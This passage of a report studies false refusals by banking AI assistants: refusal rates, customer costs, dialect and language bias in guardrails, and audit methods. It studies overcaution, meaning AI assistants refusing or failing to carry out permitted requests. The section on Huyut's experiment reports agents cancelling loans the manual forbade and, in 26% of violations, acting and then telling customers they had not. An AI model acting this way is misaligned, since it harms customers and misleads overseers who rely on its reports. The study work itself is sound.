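The 22% is the ratio of abstentions to other examples in the final training set, which has 17,795 abstentions and 80,853 other examples. Abstentions are only 18% of the total. If a bank misread the 22% as a share of the total and built its training set that way, its ratio would be about 28%. If the team measured every step the same way, that is past the point at which their model became too cautious.

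FinRAG-12B has also run in a real service. In the credit-union sample mentioned earlier, which covers seven months of 2025, an older model handled 1,044 queries and FinRAG-12B handled the other 2,253. Both models used the same documents and search step. FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of its queries, compared with 77.4% for the older model, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Satisfaction was also higher with FinRAG-12B, at 62.9% compared with 59.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

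Most of the rise in satisfaction came from resolving more queries. Satisfaction was only slightly higher with the new model than with the old one, both for resolved queries (66.7% against 65.0%) and for unresolved ones (25.9% against 23.7%). Not all of the 13.7% of queries that FinRAG-12B left unresolved are false refusals.

### Requests that need an action

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, studied how often agents break conduct rules and how often they fail to do what the rules require. The experiment used a fictional bank whose manual paraphrases EU law in areas such as consumer credit, payments and data protection. Customers made requests such as cancelling a loan, refunding a fee or dealing with an unauthorised payment. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five set-ups, for a total of 3,120 episodes. Huyut fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance.

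A program scored each episode from the agent's actions and messages. It recorded a violation if the agent did or disclosed something forbidden, and an over-refusal if the agent left out a required action, such as processing a permitted withdrawal, paying a refund in full or escalating a case. This is broader than a false refusal, since an agent that doesn't escalate a case may not have refused the customer anything.

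In the basic set-up, the agent had the whole manual and called one tool at a time. It committed violations in 9.6% of episodes and over-refused in 1.6% (10 of 624). The published totals imply over-refusal rates between 0.5% and 2.1% for the five set-ups, and about 1.3% overall, assuming no episode was counted as both a violation and an over-refusal. The agents therefore committed violations far more often than they over-refused. Their most common error was cancelling a loan when the manual did not allow it, and miscounting days was a major cause.

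The 1.6% is a share of all episodes, including those in which the agent should only have refused. If half the episodes called for an action, the rate among those would be about 3%. The rate also depends on how hard the cases are. In a first pilot with a shorter manual and simpler requests, agents handled at least 97.3% of cases correctly in every set-up. Huyut then made the task harder by giving calendar dates instead of day counts, combining several requests in one message, and adding a second message in which customers object to a refusal.

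The count also depends on the manual, because some of its rules are stricter than the law they paraphrase. If a bank finds that a complex investment doesn't suit a customer's knowledge and experience, EU law requires a warning, but the manual requires a refusal. The scoring counts that refusal as correct, even though a bank with a different manual could have warned the customer and gone ahead.

One set-up added a second copy of the same model as a reviewer. It read the manual and the conversation, then approved or blocked each action that would change an account and each message to the customer. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. Over-refusals went from ten episodes to nine, although Huyut had predicted a rise. The reviewer blocked something in 14.1% of episodes and gave the agent its reasons, which may have let the agent find a permitted way to help. With so few over-refusals, though, the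 experiment could easily have missed a small increase.

However, Huyut cites Ahn and Kim's *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), which compared ways of enforcing rules on the same model and found that a bolt-on guardrail blocked violations but over-refused. Huyut gives no figures from that comparison. Huyut also cites Tanveer (2026), in which a same-model reviewer rejected 35% of correct answers in mathematics. A bank that adds a reviewer should therefore measure over-refusal again with its own model and rules.

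The four models are medium-sized and could run on a bank's own computers, and Huyut switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might count days correctly and make fewer errors of both kinds. The simulated bank also had no separate harm filter on customers' messages, so its over-refusal rate leaves out one of the main sources of false refusals in a real assistant.

### Why the rates differ

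The kind of request probably explains most of the spread. Two of Meta's filters appear in both TRIDENT and the tests by Kang and colleagues. Llama Guard 4 rejected 0.72% of the questions about company reports but flagged 46% of the harmless FINRA requests. For Llama Guard 3 (8B), the figures were 0.83% and 48%. The two teams may have run the filters differently, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly sixtyfold gap.

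Suppose 98% of the harmless messages a bank receives are ordinary and 2% concern sensitive subjects such as fraud. At the two rates above, Llama Guard 4 would flag about 1.6% of all harmless messages, and more than half of those flags would fall on the sensitive 2%.

The studies also test different parts of a system. Kang and colleagues tested guardrails alone, and a flag becomes a refusal only if the bank sets the guardrail to block. Katerenchuk and colleagues supplied the passages in their 258-question test, so it includes no refusals caused by a failed search. Huyut tested a whole agent, but without the usual filters. A bank can't add the rates together, because different parts of the system may refuse the same request.

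Some counts, possibly including that of Katerenchuk and colleagues, miss soft refusals. Huyut's scoring catches them when a request needs an action. If a customer is owed a refund but gets only a polite paragraph about refunds, the program detects that no money moved and records an over-refusal. This check doesn't work when the customer only wanted information.

In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel. Someone who read only the transcript would record a correct refusal. The scripted second message may have encouraged these denials, so the 26% is approximate. Agents very rarely claimed to have completed something they hadn't.

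The same refusals can produce very different percentages. The 15 wrongful refusals by the two-stage version of FinRAG-12B are 6% of all the questions, at least 7% of the answerable ones, and 44% of the refusals. A bank can use the first figure to estimate its total number of wrongful refusals. The second is a customer's chance of having an answerable question refused, and staff can use the third to judge how far to trust a refusal.

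### What a bank would have to log

None of these rates transfers directly to another assistant, so a bank has to measure its own rate to know it. For each request, it would need to log the customer's message, the layer that refused it and the reason. If a filter was involved, the bank should also log the risk score and the threshold at the time. The log should also include the passages the search step retrieved, any draft reply that the output filter blocked, and every action the agent attempted or completed. Without the draft and the actions, reviewers can't tell whether the assistant had a good answer ready or whether it really declined the task.

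Reviewers judging a random sample of refusals should check each one against all the bank's documents, to catch false refusals caused by a failed search. They also need a second sample, from conversations with no explicit refusal, to find soft refusals.

As an illustration, suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month and explicitly refuses 3,000. Reviewers read 400 of the refusals and find that 240, or 60%, were wrong, which suggests 1,800 wrongful refusals in the month. They also read 1,000 of the other 97,000 conversations and find ten soft refusals of legitimate requests, which suggests another 970, for an estimated total of 2,770. If every request was legitimate except the 1,200 that the assistant rightly refused, it wrongly refused about 2.8% of legitimate requests. A bank that counted only explicit refusals would report 1.8%.

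Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the second sample. Ten cases in 1,000 are consistent with about 530 to 1,780 soft refusals in the month, so reviewers would have to read several thousand conversations to get a precise figure. They can find soft refusals faster by looking at customers who rephrased the same question or phoned the bank soon afterwards. That requires the bank to link its chat and phone records. The bank also can't treat those customers as typical when it calculates the overall rate.

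Fraud reports and other sensitive requests need separate samples. If they make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20, too few to show whether the assistant turns away one in ten of these customers or one in three.

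## What a false refusal costs the customer

A refusal rate counts a customer who could not find out when a branch opens the same as one who could not report a stolen card. How much each customer loses depends on the request and what they do next. They may reword the message, wait for a member of staff, give up, or ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no information about their account.

### Trying again

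A customer who rewords a message and then gets an answer loses only a minute or so. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) studied how often rewording works in 17,136 exchanges between 1,685 customers and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot in mid-2017. The chatbot failed to move the conversation forward in 9.4% of all exchanges, and in 25% of those where customers typed their own words instead of pressing a button. In about half of the failures, it did not recognise the request and typically asked the customer to rephrase, which has much the same effect as a soft refusal. In the rest, it misread the request.

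After a failure, 65% of customers' responses were attempts to quit, including temporary changes of subject. The other main response was to reword the message. Repeated rewording and three failures in a row were signs that a customer was about to leave.

That chatbot matched each message to a fixed set of intentions, and a modern assistant should misunderstand far fewer messages. But rewording may help less when a harm filter has blocked a message than when a chatbot has misunderstood it. A scam victim who explains the problem in more detail will probably use more of the words that triggered the filter.

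Customers may also resent being suspected. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about refusals in mental health support. Users said they felt insulted and surveilled when a model misread their intent as risky, and some wanted it to ask what they meant before refusing. A fraud victim could easily feel the same if their bank's assistant treated them as a suspect.

### Waiting for staff

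A customer who asks for a person usually has to wait, and may then have to start again. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models how customers choose between chatbots and staff, uses the term "cold transfer" for a handoff that restarts the process. Customers prefer a "warm" transfer, in which the conversation continues, but chatbots typically can't provide one. Deloitte found a similar problem in bank call centres in a 2026 survey of 100 bank customers and 30 executives: callers with complex problems often have to explain them again after each transfer.

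For most requests, a customer who is wrongly refused loses time, but if a fraud is under way they can lose a great deal of money. The BBC's *‘I lost £165k to fraud in an hour’* describes a business customer of Revolut, an app-based finance company, whom scammers tricked in February 2024. When he realised, he found no dedicated helpline, so he used the app's chat to ask Revolut to freeze his account. His message took 23 minutes to reach a department that could do so, and in that time the scammers took another £67,000. The report doesn't say that an AI assistant refused his request, so the case shows only how much a delay can cost.

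Faster help would not have saved every victim. In another Revolut case that the BBC reported, scammers took £160,000 from a company in seven minutes. Freezing a card may not be enough either. Which?, a UK consumer group, describes a customer whose card was frozen until the fraudsters unfroze it through the app. A refusal therefore costs the victim only the part of the loss that prompt and competent help would have prevented.

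### Giving up

A customer who gives up might pay a late fee, miss the deadline for disputing a charge, or stay on a more expensive loan. In 17.6% of the responses that Li and colleagues recorded, the customer left the chatbot for more than ten days, and most of those the researchers could follow for a month did not return. Some of them may have phoned the bank instead, so it is hard to say how many customers give up on their request.

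Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with general chatbots to estimate how much a refusal itself contributes to people leaving. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, that rate was 3 to 17 percentage points lower after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

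Comparing refused and answered users directly would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, the gap between the two groups was 21 points before Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts and 3 points afterwards. In one dataset, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

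Kireyev warns against applying these figures to consumer products, since many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. A bank could apply the same method to its own logs, but it would have to measure success differently, by checking whether customers got what they came for, because a customer who learns the branch's opening hours has no reason to send another message.

Giving up can also affect later requests. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers across industries and found that only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If people do as they say, one false refusal could stop a customer from using the assistant for things it does well.

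### Asking a general-purpose chatbot

A refused customer can ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. If the question is how fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages differ, the customer may well get a good answer and lose very little. But the chatbot can't freeze a card, open a dispute or see why the bank charged a fee. It may also describe another bank's policy or last year's rates, which could lead the customer to choose a worse loan. To get a more specific answer, the customer may paste in a bank statement, which creates a privacy risk.

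Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to have used a third-party AI tool as the company's own chatbot in their latest service interaction. The survey doesn't show that refusals were the reason.

Surveys differ on how much people trust the answers. Ni (2026) reports in *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era* that consumers increasingly trust third-party AI tools nearly as much as their own bank. But when Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 US bank customers, 46% trusted the accuracy of such tools' banking recommendations, while 79% trusted information on their bank's website. In the same survey, 72% were concerned about sharing financial details with the tools.

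### The US complaints record

The main public record of complaints about bank chatbots is *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. It draws on customers' complaints to the agency, a review of the market that included the ten largest US commercial banks, and published research. It cites a general consumer survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person after the chatbot failed to help them. The study is useful evidence of what goes wrong with bank chatbots, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

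Several customers complained about "doom loops", the study's term for exchanges in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful replies and offers no route to a person. One customer got stuck in a loop while trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another wanted to contest a debt with a company where they had no account, but the chatbot kept telling them to log in. A third spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a credit report that their mortgage company could not open, which delayed their refinancing.

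The CFPB was particularly concerned about disputes. A chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words. Even then, a chatbot that can only repeat the bank's records cannot help a customer who says those records are wrong. In the study's main example, a customer was told twice that the bank would open a dispute and give conditional credit within 48 hours, but no dispute appeared. The customer refers to "agents", so some of these replies may have come from people. The CFPB makes the same criticism of staff who follow a rigid script.

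The study also says that chatbots trained on few dialects are harder for people with limited English to use, and that these customers are among those whose problems chatbots more often fail to resolve. It gives no figures for the difference.

The CFPB's study of chatbots warns firms that they may break the law if a chatbot gives inaccurate information, fails to recognise that a customer is invoking a legal right, or fails to protect personal data. It also warns that cutting access to staff will probably make service worse and reduce trust. The study gives two reasons firms might cut access anyway: a chatbot saves an estimated $0.70 or so per interaction, and some customers, such as those of mortgage servicers, can't choose another provider. The warnings create no new obligations, because the CFPB published the study as an "issue spotlight" and not as a rule or an interpretation of the law.

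The evidence is also old. The eight complaints the study quotes date from June 2020 to January 2023, and all but one predate the release of ChatGPT. Most banks' chatbots at the time followed simple rules. The study covers failures of every kind, including crashes, misunderstandings and wrong answers, and none of the quoted complaints is clearly about a safety filter. The study still shows what can happen to customers who can't get help, whatever the cause.

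### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys suggest that assistants still do worst on the requests that matter most. JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) draws on responses from 18,028 US bank and credit card customers between January and March 2026. Only 28% of customers using national banks' and card companies' apps used the virtual assistants. Their overall satisfaction with the app was 18 points higher on a 1,000-point scale, but they were also younger and more comfortable with technology, which may explain the difference. Satisfaction with the assistants dropped sharply when customers tried to resolve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud. JD Power attributes this to customers having too few ways to reach a person. It doesn't publish the size of the drop or the share of contacts that went unresolved.

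DECTA's *AI in Banking Apps*, a 2026 survey, gives a figure for unresolved contacts, but only for 1,162 people whose app had blocked, declined or paused a payment. DECTA sells payment infrastructure, so it has an interest in the subject. It found that 76.3% of this group had dealt with a chatbot at some point. The chatbot solved the problem for 11.4% of those customers, 50% had to go on to a person, and 14.9% never got a real resolution. The published results don't account for the remaining quarter or so.

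Of all 1,162 people, 15% missed a bill or paid a late fee. The blocked payment caused this, and a failed chat could at most have made it worse. The 11.4% is also not a general success rate, because a blocked payment is a harder problem than most customers bring to a chat.

Sometimes the handoff fails. *The reputational cost of a bad chatbot experience* (Booijen, 2026), a study for Backbase, the supplier of FinRAG-12B, found that about one in six negative reviews of US banks ended with the customer being told to visit a branch or send a letter or fax. People who write negative reviews are not typical customers, but for someone with a stolen card, that instruction is little better than a refusal.

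Satisfaction scores may not reveal which failures harmed customers most. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people carry out tasks with a prototype banking and insurance chatbot. Some participants had critical tasks and others had minor ones, and the chatbot failed on one task for most participants. A failure lowered trust, which recovered if a later task succeeded. But participants' ratings after the interaction did not differ significantly between critical and minor tasks. The participants were acting out scenarios and had no money at stake, so real customers might react more strongly. Deloitte's 2025 survey has a related weakness, since respondents generally rated bank chatbots positively, but mostly for simple tasks.

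### Expected cost

The expected cost of a refusal depends on whether the customer gives up or persists. If *p* is the chance that a refused customer gives up, *L* is the loss from giving up and *D* is the cost of delay to a customer who persists, the expected cost is *pL* + (1 − *p*)*D*. The values below are illustrative.

| | Branch-hours question | Stolen-card report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of giving up (*p*) | 50% | 10% |
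| Loss from giving up (*L*) | £2 | £400 |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | £0.50 | £60 |
| **Expected cost of one refusal** | **£1.25** | **£94** |

Half of the customers who ask about opening hours give up, and a few of them make a wasted trip. The other half spend a couple of minutes looking up the answer. Most customers with a stolen card keep trying until they reach someone, but the thief can keep spending in the meantime. The £400 and £60 losses are before any refund, and the law often limits how much of them the customer bears.

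On these numbers, one refused stolen-card report costs £94, as much as about 75 refused branch-hours questions. Customers who persist account for £54 of that, so a bank that counts only abandoned conversations would miss more than half of the cost.

Now suppose two assistants each receive 98,000 branch-hours questions and 2,000 stolen-card reports in a month.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
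| Branch-hours questions refused | 980 (1%) | 490 (0.5%) |
| Stolen-card reports refused | 20 (1%) | 200 (10%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 1.0% | 0.69% |
| **Expected cost to customers** | **£3,105** | **£19,413** |

Assistant B has a lower refusal rate than Assistant A, but its refusals cost customers more than six times as much. Even for Assistant A, stolen-card reports make up only 2% of refusals but about 61% of the cost.

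The cost also depends on how the assistant refuses. Suppose it can't handle a stolen-card report but immediately connects customers to the fraud team, so that only 2% give up and the delay costs the others £5 each. The expected cost falls from £94 to £12.90, although the refusal rate hasn't changed.

For each type of request, a bank could replace these values with its own by checking refused customers' accounts for late fees and fraud losses after the refusal.

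### When a refusal is better than a wrong answer

Banks often have good reason to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. If a refusal costs the customer *C*, a wrong answer costs *W*, and the assistant's answer has a probability *q* of being wrong, refusing is better when *qW* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a customer asks whether their mortgage has an early repayment charge. A wrong "no" could lead them to repay early and owe £3,000, while a refusal means a phone call that takes £5 of their time. If the customer would act on the answer, the assistant should answer only if it is wrong less than once in 600 times. If a wrong answer about branch hours leads to a wasted trip costing £10, and a refusal costs £1.25, the assistant should answer as long as it is right more than seven times in eight.

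The mortgage example assumes that someone at the bank picks up the phone and knows the answer. If the customer keeps getting automated replies and can't reach a person, the refusal could cost far more than £5. If they ask a general-purpose chatbot, they may get the same wrong answer from a source that the bank can't check or correct.

Refusing does more damage than a mistake when the customer loses money by waiting and the mistake is easy to undo. If an assistant refuses to freeze a stolen card, the thief can keep spending, whereas if it freezes a card that turns out to be in the customer's coat pocket, the customer has to unfreeze it and may have an awkward moment at a checkout. The same applies when a customer asks how to pay a bill on the day it is due.

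Many requests also contain one part the assistant should leave alone and another it should deal with at once. When a scam victim asks "Can you get it back?", the assistant shouldn't guess whether the bank will recover the money, but it can still send the report to the fraud team while there may be money left to recover.

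## Unequal refusals across dialects and languages

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. An assistant causes a quality-of-service harm when it works less well for one group of users than for another, for example by refusing more harmless requests from people who write in a particular dialect. This can happen even if no rule mentions the dialect, because a guardrail with the same threshold for everyone will refuse one group more often if that group's harmless messages get higher risk scores.

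### One threshold, two groups

Suppose the risk scores of harmless messages in standard English follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the bank sets its threshold two standard deviations above their average. The guardrail then flags 2.3% of these messages. If harmless messages in a dialect have the same spread of scores but an average half a standard deviation higher, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the guardrail flags 6.7% of them.

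In general, the flag rate is 1 − Φ(*t* − *s*), where *t* is the threshold and *s* is the shift in the average, both in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A modest shift nearly triples the rate here because the threshold lies in the thin tail of the curve. A more lenient threshold lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them. At three standard deviations, the guardrail flags 0.13% of standard messages and 0.62% of dialect messages, a ratio of more than four to one.

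The bank's overall figures would barely show the problem. If one customer in 20 writes in the dialect, the original threshold gives an overall flag rate of 2.5%, close to the 2.3% for standard English alone.

The guardrail catches more harmful dialect messages only if their scores rise too. Suppose harmful messages in standard English average 3.5 standard deviations above harmless ones, and the guardrail misses 6.7% of them. If harmful dialect messages score half a standard deviation higher still, it misses 2.3% of those. If only the harmless dialect messages score higher, the guardrail flags more of them without catching any more harmful ones.

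One cause of such a shift is the way people label training data. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, summarise the best-known evidence, a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on the data reproduced the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so some of the bias came from misreading.

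A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect's grammar and spelling as signs of harm, so it gives ordinary questions written in that dialect higher harm scores. The 2019 classifiers are much older than current guardrails and dealt with abuse on social media. More recent tests show that dialect can still change how a system responds, but the direction of the change differs between tests.

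### Tests on dialects

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides direct evidence of scores shifting across a fixed threshold. The study examined filters for image generators, using 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 of them harmless. A language model rewrote each prompt in five dialects.

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English. The rate rose to 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, hardly changed in Indian English, and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English. A prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above the filter's threshold of 0.5.

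The dialect features themselves seem to have caused most of the increase in NSFW-T's false-positive rate. To check whether the filter was reacting to unusual text in general, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed the false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

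OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. The filter would not have refused writers of the latter two dialects more often, but it would have let more of their harmful prompts through.

No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, and the Chicano English result needs particular caution. The harmless Chicano English prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, while pairs of different prompts on the same kind of subject averaged 0.56. Some of the rise to 43.8% may therefore reflect changes in content. However, when a second model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, the researchers found very little change in meaning or toxicity.

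In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested refusals by language models running without a separate filter. They collected over 24,000 responses from two open models asked to complete sentences about gender, race, religion or politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, for example as a Black man and a sales executive. Others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The table shows how often the other, Gemma-3-12B, refused the same 2,201 prompts.

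| Form of the prompt | Refused |
|---|---|
| User states that he is Black | 28.9% |
| User states that he is White | 20.7% |
| User states that he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Instruction in African American English | 5.4% |
| Plain instruction in standard English | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.8% |

African American English produced fewer refusals than prompts that stated an identity, but slightly more than the plain instruction in standard English (119 against 100). Haq and Saldías's description of dialect as a "jailbreak" that reduces refusals therefore holds for African American English only in the first comparison. Stating an identity raised the refusal rate by 16 percentage points even for White users, so much of the increase seems to come from the personal introduction. The eight-point gap between Black and White users is better evidence of an effect of race.

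Of the 1,743 refusals, 38 were hard and the rest, almost 98%, were soft. The soft refusals were typically requests for the full prompt. Such a request can be a sensible reply to half a sentence, but the model often completed the same half-sentence when the user's stated identity or dialect was different. Counting only hard refusals would have made White users look worse treated than Black users, because White users received 15 and Black users seven.

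The researchers used only one instruction in each dialect and repeated it for every prompt, so another sentence in the same dialect might have produced a different refusal rate. The identity result could still matter to a bank, because customers may mention their nationality when they ask which documents they need to open an account, and an assistant may also receive personal details from a stored profile.

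The study closest to a bank's situation is *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025), which tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, in the company's own app. The researchers used a rule-based tool to put example questions published by Amazon into five dialects. They also made less formal versions, first without capitals, then without punctuation, and finally with typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand.

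They recorded whether Rufus was unsure, meaning that it asked for clarification or said it lacked information, and whether its answer was wrong. Rufus was unsure significantly more often in Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. It was also wrong significantly more often in those two dialects and in African American English. Typos made the differences larger.

Many of the errors occurred when questions left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus answered 6% of product questions wrongly when they included the verb and 69% when they left it out. In the second case, it searched for other products instead of answering. For the customer, this is much like a soft refusal, although a harm filter may not have been involved. A bank's topic classifier could similarly misread "My card blocked?" and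 send the customer to a page about ordering a card.

The tool covers few features of Chicano English and left many of the prompts for that dialect unchanged. The lack of a significant penalty for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus handles it well.

These studies conflict partly because they tested different things. Kim and colleagues' results show that one filter can penalise a dialect that another treats normally, so a bank can't assume that its own filter will behave like either. Harvey and colleagues tested a complete live assistant, which is what customers use, but their method can't show which part failed. Haq and Saldías's results suggest that the main model can treat customers unequally even if the filters are fair.

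None of the three studies tested a live financial assistant, so they don't show how often a bank's assistant refuses customers who write in a dialect. They also used only typed text. On a phone line, speech recognition errors could add to the differences.

### Tests on languages

Some gaps between languages are larger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, presents an open guardrail in two sizes, trained on 46 languages. The table gives its error rates on the developers' own multilingual test.

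| Language group | Small model: harmless flagged | Small model: harmful missed | Larger model: harmless flagged | Larger model: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
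| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The small model flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Indic languages, a group that includes Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. That is about three times the English rate of 22.1% in the same table. The developers instead compare it with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks and makes the gap look about sixteenfold.

The guardrail blocks more harmless messages and misses more harmful ones in Indic languages than in English, so changing the threshold would only reduce one error by increasing the other. It needs to get better at telling harmless from harmful messages in these languages.

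The guardrail flags far more harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages than in the other groups, even though harmful examples form a larger share of their training data (28.7% and 30.1%) than for European and Semitic languages (26.7%) or for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%). The developers blame thin training data and say that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples, which their own figures contradict. Translation quality or the base model's weaker grasp of some languages might explain more, but the developers don't report testing either.

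An earlier version of the guardrail learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. The developers had translated only the harmful examples, so almost all the training text in those scripts was harmful. The guardrail flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each local scenario, they wrote two safe and two unsafe requests, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. Nearly half of the specialised guardrails scored 53.1 or less out of 100 on F1, which falls with both false flags and misses. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guardrails tended to flag harmless ones. Closed commercial models made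 far fewer errors of both kinds.

Refusal counts are also harder to interpret when a model writes poorly. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with an unsafe request because their reply was incomplete or barely readable. They warn that this "incidental non-assistance" can make a model look safer than it is. The same model may give an equally useless reply to a harmless request, and an unreadable answer about a blocked card is in effect a soft refusal for the customer. Another AI model rated the language of Gemma 4 31B's replies at 73.5 out of 100 in English and 46.8 in the African languages.

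A low rate of false flags in one language can also be misleading, because the system may be missing more harmful statements in that language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and on harmless ones that resembled hate speech. The three guardrail models among them flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hateful ones. Qwen3Guard's larger version flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi statements and missed 77.1% of the hateful ones that used no slurs or insults. In English, it flagged 26.2% and missed 8.6%.

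The Hindi in this test was in Latin script, as people often write it online, whereas HaloGuard's training data uses Devanagari. The two studies tested different guardrails, so their results for Hindi don't contradict each other. They suggest that a bank should test both scripts, because the same customer may use either.

Both errors can also be common in the same language. PolyGuard, another of the guardrails, flagged 69.0% of harmless statements in Arabic, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, its second-highest miss rate. All three authors work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harm, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fail. But they used public test sets and open models, so other researchers can check the results. None of the guardrails was designed as a hate-speech filter, and the results may not apply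 to questions about fraud or accounts.

A bank can avoid these filter errors by accepting only English, as NatWest does in its fraud assistant, but then every request in another language depends on the handoff.

### A paired-message audit

A bank can measure unequal treatment by sending its assistant the same request in two forms and comparing the replies. Harvey and colleagues set out five steps for such an audit: choose the chatbot, collect realistic questions, rewrite them in each dialect, collect the replies, and compare their quality.

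The questions should come from the bank's own traffic, with personal details removed, and should include enough fraud reports, disputes and other sensitive requests to analyse separately. Ideally, customers or paid writers who use the dialect would rewrite them. Other speakers should then check that each version sounds natural and that the request is unchanged. Harvey and colleagues recommend rule-based tools when this is too expensive, and warn that language models tend to exaggerate dialects. Their tool mainly changes grammar, so it would not supply the words a community uses for money, debt or being cheated.

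The bank should send each version through the whole system in a new conversation. If the assistant's replies vary between attempts, the bank should send each message several times. Reviewers who read the dialect or language then mark each reply as a hard refusal, a soft refusal, a wrong answer or a useful answer. They should not know which version of the question produced a reply in English.

Suppose a bank tests 400 harmless requests in this way and gets the following results.

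| | Dialect version refused | Dialect version answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard version refused** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **Standard version answered** | 22 | 362 | 384 |
| **Total** | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The assistant refused 8% of the dialect versions and 4% of the standard ones. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the bank needs only the 28 requests where the two versions had different outcomes. The assistant refused only the dialect version in 22 of these and only the standard version in 6. If dialect made no difference, the split should be about even, and one at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, compares two versions of the same request, so differences in difficulty between requests do not distort the result.

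The 400 pairs should come from 400 different requests. Sabadin and colleagues found that the number of sentence templates limited the precision of their test more than the number of messages did, because messages built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. They estimate that, without pairing, an audit needs about 200 cases in each language to detect a language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% error rate. Pairing usually reduces these numbers, but the bank still needs enough cases for every type of request it wants to compare.

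When a bank compares many groups, some group will always come last. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and the bank tests 100 messages in each, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. A bank that ranked its languages by these results could spend money fixing a gap that doesn't exist.

The audit also needs pairs of harmful messages, so that the bank can compare misses as well as false refusals. It should record the guardrail's risk score for every message, including those that pass. Scores can show a shift even when few messages cross the threshold, and they help the bank choose a remedy. If harmless and harmful messages in a dialect both score higher by a similar amount, the guardrail still separates them well, but the threshold is wrong for that dialect. If only the harmless ones score higher, the guardrail separates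 them less well.

Outsiders would find this harder. Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't test a chatbot on a large scale build a copy from its instructions and a public model. Their copy of Rufus agreed with the original more than 90% of the time on whether a reply was unsure. But unless the auditor can reproduce the company's guardrails, the copy will lack one of the main things a refusal audit has to test. A consumer group would probably have to put its questions to the real assistant by hand.

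### Changing the data, the message or the threshold

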